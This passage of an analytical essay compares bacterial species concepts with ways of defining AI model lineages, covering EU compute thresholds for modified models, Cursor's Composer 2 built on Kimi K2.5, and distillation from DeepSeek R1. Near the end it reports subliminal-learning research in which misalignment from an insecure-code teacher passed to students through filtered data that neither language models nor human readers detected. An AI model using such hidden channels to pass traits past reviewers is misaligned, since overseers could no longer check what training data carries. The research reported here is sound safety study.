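Which kind occurs depends on how fast recombination is compared with selection. Suppose a population has $N$ cells, a new mutation gives an advantage of $s$ per generation, and recombination replaces a cell's copy of some other gene with probability $r$ per generation. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the share of the final population that still has the original mutant's copy of that other gene is

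$$N^{-r/s}.$$

With a billion cells and a 1% advantage, a recombination rate of one in a million gives 99.8%, so nearly all the old variation disappears, while a rate of one in a thousand gives about 13%, so most of it survives.

*Gene-specific selective sweeps in bacteria and archaea caused by negative frequency-dependent selection* points to a possible cause other than frequent recombination, namely selection in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. Viruses that attack the most common strain could have this effect. No single genome can then take over, so a useful gene has time to move into many different genomes.

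Cohan's group has argued that populations can stay adapted to different niches despite some gene exchange. This addresses the worry that ecotypes would blend together, but not the objection that a sweep may leave most of an ecotype's diversity in place. If sweeps do leave it in place, the members of an ecotype share a fate only at particular genes, not across their whole genomes.

Experiments suggest that both patterns occur. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed *E. coli* that had invaded the guts of mice. In four mice with no resident *E. coli* strain, the invader split into new ecotypes that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. In three mice with a resident strain, the invader went through repeated sweeps accompanied by gene transfer.

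### The counterpart in AI

Applying Cohan's model to AI would make a lineage whatever one developer updates, replaces or withdraws together. This definition is an analogy that neither Cohan nor any AI researcher has published.

Under this definition, all the copies of a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers form one lineage. Fine-tunes that customers make through the company's interface belong to it too, if they stop working when the company retires the base model. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version but cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded, so publishing weights can start as many lineages as there are organisations running them independently.

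Cohan's own criterion is the niche, which groups AI models differently than common control does. Coding assistants from several companies compete for the same programmers, and a much better one could take most of the others' users. By niche they would be one lineage, although they may share neither weights nor owners. This is awkward because, in the ecotype model, the bacteria in a niche are close relatives that all descend from the winner of the last sweep, but a company that loses users can train a better model of its own and win them back.

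Defining a lineage by common control avoids grouping rivals together, but it makes the lineage depend on business decisions. A company can withdraw a model that is doing well, or keep an old one running beside its successor. A takeover could turn two lineages into one without changing any weights.

In a gene-specific sweep, a useful gene spreads across strains while the rest of their genomes remain different. AI training methods also spread this way. When a method works, many developers adopt it and their models gain the same skill, so models under separate control can become more alike without any one model displacing the others.

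### The European Union's rules

The European Union has had to decide when someone who changes a model becomes responsible for the changed version. Its AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act, acknowledge that distillation, quantization and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. Their solution depends heavily on who makes the changes, though they do not mention lineages.

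Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle and creates no new model, whether it happens before or after release. The guidelines set no limit on how much training the provider can add. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier version allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model.

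Different rules apply to another company that modifies the model. It becomes the provider of the modified version only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a practical test, the European Commission uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. If the original model took $C_0$ operations and the modification took $C_m$, the company is presumptively a provider when

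$$C_m > \frac{C_0}{3}.$$

A company that cannot find out or estimate $C_0$ instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ otherwise.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. If a modification updates every weight by ordinary training on text, the number of weights cancels out, and the rule depends on whether the company used more than a third as much data as the original developer.

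A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. However, if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk.

A customer may fine-tune a model through the provider's interface without holding the weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may then be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the provider modified the model.

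Small modifications can also add up. Suppose five companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive. The final model has used $1.3^5$, or about 3.7, times the original compute, but no company has crossed the threshold if each measures against the model it received. Chains of close matches cause a similar problem for the 95% rule in bacteria.

The lifecycle and one-third rules seem unchanged in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that summer through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to either rule, and the European Commission still listed the 2025 guidelines on its website in August. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review a compute threshold. Because the review was part of a plan for secondary legislation,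 the threshold was more likely one in the Act itself than the one-third rule, which appears only in the guidelines.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. But they guide the Commission's enforcement, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Newer advice from its AI Office also refers to control. Under this advice, duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

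### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The Commission expected few modifications to cross the threshold at first, but Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026, appears to have crossed it easily. Cursor, a coding tool now called Grok Build, announced the model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer found an identifier that referred to Kimi, and one of Cursor's founders acknowledged the omission. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described the use as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

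According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company made the model by taking Kimi's 1.04 trillion weights and continuing pretraining on mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training adjusts the weights to favour the better attempts. The tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's software.

A Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. If the base accounts for a share $f$ of the total, then

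$$\frac{C_m}{C_0} = \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With $f = 1/4$, the ratio is 3, so Cursor's modification used three times Kimi's original compute, which is nine times the threshold. The modification would have crossed the threshold with any base share below three quarters.

Robinson's figure may not count compute in the same way as the guidelines. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate attempts as well as to adjust the weights. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights, which may exclude some of the compute used to generate attempts. But Cursor would still be above the threshold if at least a ninth of its reported compute counted.

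Cursor's additions could also change which duties apply. Under the guidelines, the compute total used to assess a model's systemic risk includes the compute used to produce any weights it started from. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2's total compute is four times Kimi's. If training Kimi took more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, Composer 2's total would exceed $10^{25}$, the level above which the Act presumes a model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk.

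Composer 2 is a Kimi model by descent, because Cursor started from Kimi's trained weights. It would also fail South Korea's requirement that a developer start from newly initialised weights, no matter how much training Cursor added. If common control defines a lineage, Composer 2 belongs to Cursor's lineage, because Cursor decides when to update or replace it. Whether a common controller makes several models a single actor is a separate question.

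If Moonshot had done the same training, the result would not count as a new model under the guidelines. Two identical weight files could therefore have different statuses, one as a later stage of Kimi K2.5 and the other as a modified model with a new provider. This makes sense as a way to assign responsibility, though it would be a strange way to classify models by what they are. Moonshot already has to keep its documentation up to date as it changes its own model. It cannot do this for another company's training, so the duty has to pass to that company.

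Models that different companies are responsible for can still share safety flaws. If someone finds a dangerous weakness in Kimi K2.5, Moonshot can fix the copies it runs, but not Composer 2. Cursor would have to check whether Composer 2 has the same weakness, even if the two models count as separate lineages.

The two definitions could soon diverge further. Cursor built Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi checkpoint, but it is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If that model replaces Composer 2.5 in the same product, it will belong to the same lineage under the common-control definition but start a new one under the descent definition. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If the total includes Kimi's training, that share is 17 times the threshold, but by descent Composer 2.5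 is still as much a Kimi model as Composer 2.

### Whether compute shows how much a model has changed

The one-third rule is based on the assumption that that much extra training changes a model significantly, although the European Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Composer 2 allows a partial test of this assumption, because Cursor ran it and several other models on the same three coding benchmarks. The table gives the scores from those runs, and the last column adds up the differences between each model's scores and Composer 2's.

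| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | Total difference from Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 6.4 |

Composer 2 improved most over Kimi on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual was much smaller, and it almost disappears against the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi. Tripling the original compute therefore had very different effects even within software engineering. These benchmarks don't measure how Composer 2 changed outside coding, or whether it became more dangerous.

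The total in the last column resembles a measure proposed by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would estimate several broad cognitive abilities for the original and modified models, then add up the absolute differences:

$$d = \sum_i \lvert c_i - c'_i \rvert.$$

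Here $c_i$ is the original model's level on ability $i$ and $c'_i$ is the modified model's. Coding scores are only a rough substitute for such abilities, but they show why this measure cannot identify a lineage. On these scores, Composer 2 is much closer to GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, than to the model it came from. The measure can show that a model has changed, but convergence affects this measure just as it affects output distance.

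Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing models' answers question by question. Two models with the same overall score may get different questions right, so this method can reveal changes that a comparison of abilities would miss. But the result depends more on the choice of questions. They see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and leave the threshold to policymakers. Under their framework, unlike under the guidelines, a provider's own changes can produce a new model.

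Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) says improved capability is likely to be a good proxy for some risks, but a regulator could assess it only by testing the model after the modification.

Cursor's experiments give some support to using compute. The company gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better after the first stage also earned higher rewards after the second. In the main training run for Composer 2, prediction error fell in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so each further improvement of the same size required several times as much. These results connect compute with skill at the task a developer trains for, but not with changes in other behaviour.

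Small modifications may change behaviour considerably too, as Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten examples suggests. Pacchiardi and colleagues list pruning, quantization and methods for removing knowledge among the changes that affect behaviour, and these can take very little training. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards with far less than a third of its original compute, so the one-third test would miss the change. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible under its broader test of whether systemic risk has changed significantly, but it would have to find the change by some other means.

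## The view that no single definition is correct

Which lineage Composer 2 belongs to depends on the definition used. It is a Kimi model by descent and a Cursor model by common control, and on three coding benchmarks it scores more like an OpenAI model than like Kimi. Biologists have a similar problem with species. They have long looked for a definition that would settle the matter, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, they now have more than twenty. Some philosophers and biologists have concluded that no single definition of species is correct.

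People who think no single definition of species is correct disagree about why. Pluralists hold that several definitions are legitimate and sort the same organisms into different groups. Similarly, a city's population depends on whether one counts the people inside the municipal boundary or everyone in the built-up area, and each count is right for some purposes. Sceptics hold that some organisms, bacteria in particular, may not form species at all, just as scattered farms don't form a city.

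### The argument for pluralism

The philosopher Marc Ereshefsky defends a version of pluralism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Species are lineages, because a group can evolve by natural selection only if its members inherit traits from one another.
2. Several processes divide life into lineages, including interbreeding, selection that keeps a group suited to its niche, and descent from an ancestor that no outsider shares.
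3. Definitions based on each of these meet the usual scientific standards, such as making testable assumptions and fitting with the rest of biology.
4. The definitions often pick out different groups.
5. Therefore no single definition of a species is correct.

Evidence from bacteria gives the fourth premise good support. Definitions based on recombination and on ecotypes sometimes group the same strains differently. Even biologists who agree to classify by ancestry can get different species depending on which genes they compare, because of gene transfer. Ereshefsky thinks biologists know enough to see that nature contains more than one kind of lineage, so he does not attribute these differences to ignorance.

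Critics object that pluralism lets anyone invent a species definition. The third premise is meant to prevent this by requiring a definition to pass the same tests as any other scientific idea. Other critics would keep only the definition based on interbreeding, because they think interbreeding has mattered most in evolution. But most organisms reproduce asexually, so under that definition most of life would belong to no species.

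The philosopher Matthew Barker disputes the second premise. He argues that pluralists have not shown that interbreeding lineages and ecological lineages are different kinds of thing, because many examples of the two do not differ in ways that help explain or predict anything. He suggests that species share a common effect instead of a common cause, which is that the processes holding them together reinforce one another. In one South American plant, for example, selection for a flower colour that attracts pollinators also spreads the plant's genes more widely between populations. Barker presents the common effect as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

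Ereshefsky also concludes that "species" may not name a real category in nature, although particular species such as *Homo sapiens* are real. Brigandt (2002), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, accepts pluralism but thinks biology still needs a general concept of species. The disagreement matters little for counting, because if biologists dropped the word, they could still count interbreeding groups or ecotypes, and the two counts would still differ.

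### The argument for scepticism

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle's doubts go deeper. Doolittle and Papke (2006), in *Genomics and the bacterial species problem*, and Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva (2009), in *On the origin of prokaryotic species*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A species is more than a convenient label only if some process keeps its members alike and distinct from outsiders.
2. The two main candidates are selective sweeps and recombination, and each works only under certain conditions. Frequent recombination stops a sweep from removing diversity, and genes from distant relatives can undo the effects of either process.
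3. Nothing guarantees that all bacteria live under the right conditions.
4. Therefore some bacteria may belong to no species, and the question of how many bacterial species exist has no principled answer.

Much of the evidence concerns bacteria that are similar by one measure and very different by another. Only 39% of the 7,638 genes found across three strains of *E. coli* were present in all three. The bacterium that causes anthrax, one that causes a type of food poisoning, and one that farmers use as a pesticide have more than 94% average nucleotide identity, enough to make them a single species by the usual rule. *Vibrio splendidus* strains from one site on the Massachusetts coast were more than 99% identical in a standard marker gene, but researchers estimated that the group contained at least a thousand distinct genotypes, with genomes that differed in length by up to a million DNA letters.

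Doolittle and Papke also describe how one bacterium could belong to several species at once. Suppose it acquires long stretches of DNA from two other groups. Each stretch still closely resembles the matching DNA in its donor group, so it can keep recombining with that DNA. If sharing a gene pool makes a species, the bacterium belongs to different species at different parts of its chromosome.

Lineages that split and die out at random also leave clusters with gaps between them, so clusters alone do not refute the sceptics. To show that a process holds a cluster together, biologists need to find tighter clusters or wider gaps than chance would produce.

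The argument establishes that bacteria need not form species, but not that they usually don't. Doolittle and his co-authors accept that some do. The later surveys that found a gap near 95% identity suggest that clusters are common, at least in the DNA that strains share, though they provide little evidence about differences in gene content. Doolittle has also softened his position. The 2009 paper predicted that the word "species" would disappear from the scientific literature on microbes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has more recently argued that the general concept is worth keeping because it organises research into the processes that produce clusters.

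### One thing with many signs

The zoologist Kevin de Queiroz (2005), in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences*, argues that the definitions of species do not really compete because they share one idea. They all treat a species as a segment of a population-level lineage that evolves separately from others. In his view, this is the only property a species must have, and reproductive isolation, visible differences and the other proposed criteria are evidence that two lineages have separated.

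The definitions may disagree because the two halves of a population do not acquire all their differences at once when it splits. They may become distinguishable long before they lose the ability to interbreed. Biologists who rely on different signs will therefore agree before the split starts and after it is complete, but disagree while it is under way, much as people can disagree over whether a child has become an adult.

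The transition can be very long. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva cite a calculation that different regions of the *E. coli* and *Salmonella enterica* chromosomes separated at different times over about 70 million years. The two groups stopped recombining early at genes that suited each to its niche, but continued to recombine elsewhere on the chromosome.

A more basic objection is that de Queiroz's definition relies on knowing what a population is. If two groups of frogs live in neighbouring valleys, whether they form one lineage or two depends on whether they belong to the same population. The obvious ways to decide that are to check whether they interbreed or how alike they are, but the definition was supposed to treat those criteria only as evidence of separate lineages. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva add that without such criteria nobody can say how far two groups must diverge to count as separate,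 or distinguish a species from a genus.

Kizirian and Donnelly (2008) define a species as a network of organisms connected by reproduction, regardless of how long it has been isolated or how different it has become. On that definition, the mole salamander, which biologists treat as one species with scattered populations, is at least ten species, and a breeding colony of fruit flies in a test tube is as much a species as the Cuban crocodile. They argue that the way members are organised does not distinguish populations, subspecies and species, so "population-level lineage" does not identify a single level at which to count.

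De Queiroz could reply that every science has vague boundaries and that biologists usually agree about which organisms form a population. That reply is fair for frogs but works less well for bacteria, because if genes come from many sources, it may be unclear whether any single line of descent counts as the lineage.

### A test in cyanobacteria

The severity of that last problem depends on how much gene exchange has obscured bacterial descent. DeSalle and Riley cite an analysis of more than 350 genomes in which most branches of the tree showed 5% to 10% gene transfer. They also tested the complaint that tree-building software finds trees in anything, by converting the text of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* into fake protein sequences and assigning blocks of it to imaginary organisms. With four or eight organisms, the software drew trees that looked fairly well supported, but with 40,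 most branches had little or no support. A well-supported tree of many real genomes is therefore unlikely to be an artefact.

Pardo-De la Hoz and colleagues compared 1,519 gene trees from 151 genomes to investigate why gene trees disagree in *Nostoc*, a genus of cyanobacteria. One possible cause is genetic exchange between separate lineages. Another is incomplete lineage sorting, which happens when a population carrying several variants of a gene splits twice in quick succession. The variants can persist through both splits and end up in the descendants in a pattern that does not match the order of the splits.

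The two causes leave different traces in groups of four strains. Any four strains can pair up in three ways, such as A with B and C with D. Let $t$ be the number of generations between the two splits, divided by the effective size of the population. If there has been no exchange, standard theory gives the probability that a gene shows the true pairing as

$$1-\tfrac{2}{3}e^{-t},$$

and the probability of each wrong pairing as $\tfrac{1}{3}e^{-t}$. When $t$ is 3, about 97% of genes show the true pairing. When $t$ is 0.1, only about 40% do, and each wrong pairing appears in about 30%. Quick splits thus produce a great deal of conflict, but the two wrong pairings stay equally common. Exchange between particular lineages tends to make one of them more common than the other.

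Up to 73.8% of the groups of four fitted the model without exchange, and 26.2% could be explained only with exchange. A single old exchange can affect many groups of four, so these percentages are not shares of the genome. The signs of exchange were mostly between close relatives that were splitting rapidly, as expected on de Queiroz's view. Branching explains most of the conflict in this genus, so the idea of a lineage still applies there.

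This doesn't mean *Nostoc* has a single correct number of lineages. Some groups were clearly separated, while others formed a continuum from about 88% to 95% identity. In one part of the tree, a single species under the 95% rule was split into five by a program that traces recent gene flow. Two of those five differ in geographical range and in the variety of fungi they live with, so the finer division has some biological meaning. The researchers also classified *Nostoc* from 2,316 lichen specimens across Alberta, Canada, and found that closely related groups remained distinct where they lived side by side. That survey used one short region of DNA, so it could have missed genetic exchange elsewhere in the genome. The researchers recommend combining several kinds of evidence instead of relying on a similarity threshold.

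### Whether disagreements about models are temporary

De Queiroz's explanation assumes that the signs of separation have a common cause. When two populations stop mixing, their DNA diverges, and as it diverges, the populations become less able to recombine. Given enough time, the criteria based on these signs should agree.

A fine-tune can look like the start of such a split. When a company downloads an open-weight model, the copy immediately has a new controller. Further training changes how the copy behaves and moves its weights away from the original's. If the company trains it for long enough, the two models will count as separate lineages by both likeness and control.

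A released model can remain only partly distinct from its base forever, because a published checkpoint doesn't change unless someone trains it, and many fine-tunes have no descendants. Bacteria, by contrast, keep dividing and mutating, so time tends to resolve doubtful cases. A fine-tune that is under separate control but behaves almost exactly like its base will be just as hard to classify in ten years.

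The properties that distinguish models also have separate causes. A developer can start with one company's weights, train on another's outputs and have a third run the result, and none of these choices determines the others. Even compatibility does not necessarily decline as models diverge, since Gilestro's image classifiers still merged well after long separate training on different classes.

Distillation into an existing model is the clearest case of permanent disagreement between descent and behaviour as criteria for lineage. Suppose a student starts from model A's weights and trains on model B's answers. By descent it belongs with A, but if the training works well enough, it may respond more like B. Training it for longer on B's answers would probably increase the resemblance to B, but its weights would still have come from A, so the two criteria would not converge.

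A merge of models A and B will always have two parents, which makes its ancestry permanently ambiguous, but its present status need not be. If a developer trains it separately for years, it can become a distinct lineage, much as some plant species began as hybrids. A model assembled from intact parts of other models resembles the mosaic bacterium that Doolittle and Papke describe, because each part has its own source, whereas a merge made by averaging has no such parts.

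One could keep de Queiroz's approach by defining a lineage by its weights alone and treating behaviour and ownership as traits. This would be consistent, and it would work for most models, since few have several parents. But it would mean choosing the descent criterion, which the other views dispute. It would also leave open whether a million running copies of one checkpoint are a population or one individual in many places. Nor do model lineages strictly evolve separately if developers train their models on the outputs of one another's models.

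Pluralism fits AI models better than scepticism does, because descent by weights, likeness and control each produce groups that people can identify. Descent by weights is often clearer than descent in bacteria. But there is no general reason to expect the three kinds of group to coincide.

### What a well-defined count requires

The lack of one correct definition does not make every count meaningless. "This city has a million inhabitants" is a perfectly good claim once the speaker says which boundary applies. By the same reasoning, "many lineages coexist" is well defined if it meets five conditions:

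1. The speaker states what makes two models members of the same lineage.
2. The speaker states the cut-off and the period.
3. Different observers who apply the rule to the same models get about the same number.
4. A small change in the cut-off does not change the number much.
5. The criterion is relevant to what people will use the count for.

For a criterion that compares pairs of models, the first condition includes a rule for turning pairs into groups. One rule puts two models in the same lineage if a chain of close matches connects them, even if the models at either end are very different. A stricter rule requires every model in a lineage to match every other. The two rules can give very different numbers of lineages from the same measurements.

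More data may not settle whether two groups are distinct if the definition states no cut-off. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva discuss salt-loving microbes that form recognisable groups but exchange a good deal of DNA across them. They say that whether to call these groups species is "not decidable by further experimentation", since the answer depends on how much blurring between groups the definition allows.

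The period matters because "coexist" can describe a moment or a lasting state. Ten lineages might exist on any given day even if developers replace all ten every year. Anyone who hopes that AIs will keep one another in check over decades needs to say whether replacements count as the same lineages. It is also unclear whether a stored checkpoint that nobody runs coexists with the others, since developers could revive it, but it cannot check or contain anything until they do.

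Observers find it hardest to agree on closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Even for open models, two careful observers could count different numbers of lineages because records are missing or because they chose different prompts.

The fourth condition can be made precise. Let $N(\tau)$ be the number of lineages at cut-off $\tau$. The count is stable if

$$\lvert N(\tau')-N(\tau)\rvert \le \varepsilon\,N(\tau) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lvert\tau'-\tau\rvert\le\delta,$$

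where $\varepsilon$ is the largest proportional change that the user of the count can tolerate. The margin $\delta$ should be at least as large as the error in the measurements, or the number could change when someone repeats them. A cut-off inside a wide gap passes this test easily, while one inside a continuum, such as the one in *Nostoc*, may fail. Over a larger range the effect can be dramatic. Doolittle and Papke quote an estimate that raising the bacterial species line from about 94% to 99% identity would multiply the number of named species by about ten.

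A count can meet the first four conditions and still be useless for a particular purpose. In conservation biology, definitions based on unique ancestry recognise considerably more species than the interbreeding definition does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some biologists prefer the interbreeding definition partly because money for protecting species is limited. Limited money may be a sensible reason to choose a definition when setting a budget, but it is not evidence of how much diversity exists. Similarly, a regulator could count AI models by controller to find out how many organisations must act to withdraw a faulty model and all its derivatives, but could not use that count to find out how many of the remaining models have the same fault.

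## Whether a distilled model inherits from its teacher

A model distilled into another developer's base belongs with that base by descent. It could belong with its teacher by likeness, but only if training on the teacher's answers makes it behave like the teacher. Researchers have tested whether this happens for useful skills, general behaviour and unintended traits, with quite different results.

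### DeepSeek's R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company also released six smaller models, which it had made by training other companies' models on R1's output. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the source of each smaller model's weights.

| Student | Base model | Developer of the base |
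|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta |

DeepSeek trained each student on about 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times. Each example was at most 32,768 tokens long, so no student was trained on more than about 79 billion tokens, and the true figure is probably much lower. Developers pretrain models like these on trillions of tokens. The students are therefore ordinary fine-tunes in the amount of training they received, and only the source of their examples is unusual.

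The distilled students clearly gained something from R1's examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that the students surpass the "original instruction-tuned counterparts", meaning the assistants that Alibaba and Meta had made themselves. DeepSeek also trained small models by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) the distilled students did better. R1's examples therefore seem to have done more than bring out an ability the base models already had and could have developed through reinforcement learning alone, at least with the amount DeepSeek tried.

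Hugging Face has since repeated the result. *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 350,000 of R1's worked solutions, and says that it replicates the reasoning of DeepSeek's own 7B student. Alibaba supplied the original weights, DeepSeek's model generated the reasoning examples, and Hugging Face did the final training.

The examples also contain habits that have little to do with reasoning. R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model, tended to write "we" or avoid the first person when solving problems. DeepSeek trained R1 on solutions written in the first person because users find them more engaging, and R1 uses "I" more often. The training examples that DeepSeek published have the same style, so the students probably learned it too. A Llama model can thus pick up a writing style that DeepSeek's staff chose for R1.

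Records of such mixed origins can easily be wrong. According to its model card, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B started from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled student models, which had started from an Alibaba model. A published benchmark of model ancestry instead lists the Nemotron model as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. Ritch measured a weight distance of 1.567 between the Nemotron model and Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as between unrelated models, and believes the benchmark is wrong.

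### Whether students resemble their teachers

A student model can learn reasoning from its teacher without resembling it in other ways. Ritch compared distilled models with their base models and their teachers, using Spanner's weight distance and PhyloLM's output distance. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the medians.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Median weight distance | Median output distance |
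|---|---|---|---|
| Student and base | 11 | 0.478 (0.287–0.690) | 0.523 (0.329–1.161) |
| Student and teacher | 4 for weights, 7 for outputs | 1.568 (1.566–1.568) | 0.987 (0.450–1.732) |
| Base and teacher | 4 for weights, 7 for outputs | 1.568 (1.566–1.568) | 0.796 (0.406–1.744) |

The weight distances were as expected. The students still overlapped a great deal with their bases, though they had moved further from them than typical fine-tunes, which have a median distance of 0.141. They were as far from their teachers as unrelated models are from each other. These distances confirm only that the teachers' influence did not come through copied weights. They don't show that the teachers had no influence, because Spanner cannot detect distillation.

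The median output distance to the teacher was 0.987 for students and 0.796 for their base models. If distillation made students resemble their teachers, the students' distance should have been the smaller of the two. The students' median distance to their bases was also smaller than to their teachers. With only seven cases and such wide intervals, the data don't establish that distillation drives models apart, but they give no support to the idea that students come to resemble their teachers in general.

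PhyloLM may be a poor test of this question because it compares only the first four characters each model adds to a fragment of text. A student trained on long worked answers might continue such a fragment much as its base model would but still answer full questions like its teacher. Wu and colleagues' method compares whole answers, so it would be better suited to finding this resemblance to the teacher.

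Ritch's figures for pruned models suggest that heavier distillation can have a larger effect. The three models that were only pruned hardly behaved like their originals. The two that were pruned and then distilled behaved much more like theirs, even though their weights had changed more. Distillation may have restored the lost behaviour, but the two groups contain different models, and ordinary training would also repair some of the damage.

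### A preference for owls

A student might also pick up traits that do not appear in its examples. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list in a strict format, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction about owls, on the rest. They then asked the student about its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, across several animals and trees, students named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time.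 Students of a teacher with no favourite named it 12% of the time. This control was needed because fine-tuning on any list of numbers could shift a model's answers about animals.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it misaligned more broadly, and then had it write out reasoning for mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless, but a student trained on it still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Language models could not reliably detect the hidden traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples.

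Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the subject of those outputs. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let $\tau$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how much each output on input $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by about $J(x)\,\tau$. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ changes its weights by

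$$\Delta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i)^{\top} J(x_i)\,\tau,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two:

$$\tau^{\top}\Delta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert J(x_i)\,\tau \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. If the two models had started from different weights, their matrices $J$ would differ and the result would not be a sum of squares. The argument covers a single step and doesn't determine how far the student moves. It also doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there got its trait from an instruction and had exactly the same weights as the student.

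The experiments nevertheless fitted the theorem. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not of students based on Qwen2.5. Preferences also didn't transfer between most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could pass them to each other. Cloud and colleagues think both models probably came from the same checkpoint.

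If subliminal learning worked only between related models, it would be a useful test of ancestry for closed models. An investigator could give one model a preference, train a second model on numbers the first generated, and see whether the second acquired the preference. This would require only fine-tuning access to both models through their owners' interfaces.

DeepSeek built R1 from a teacher and a student that shared a base. It generated solutions with R1-Zero, which it had trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and kept the readable ones with correct answers. After human annotators and language models rewrote these, DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. A hidden flaw in R1-Zero could have reached R1 this way, though the rewriting may have removed much of the signal. The students built on Qwen and Llama had different bases from their teacher, so on the 2025 evidence they seemed at much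 less risk.

### Transfer between models with separate origins

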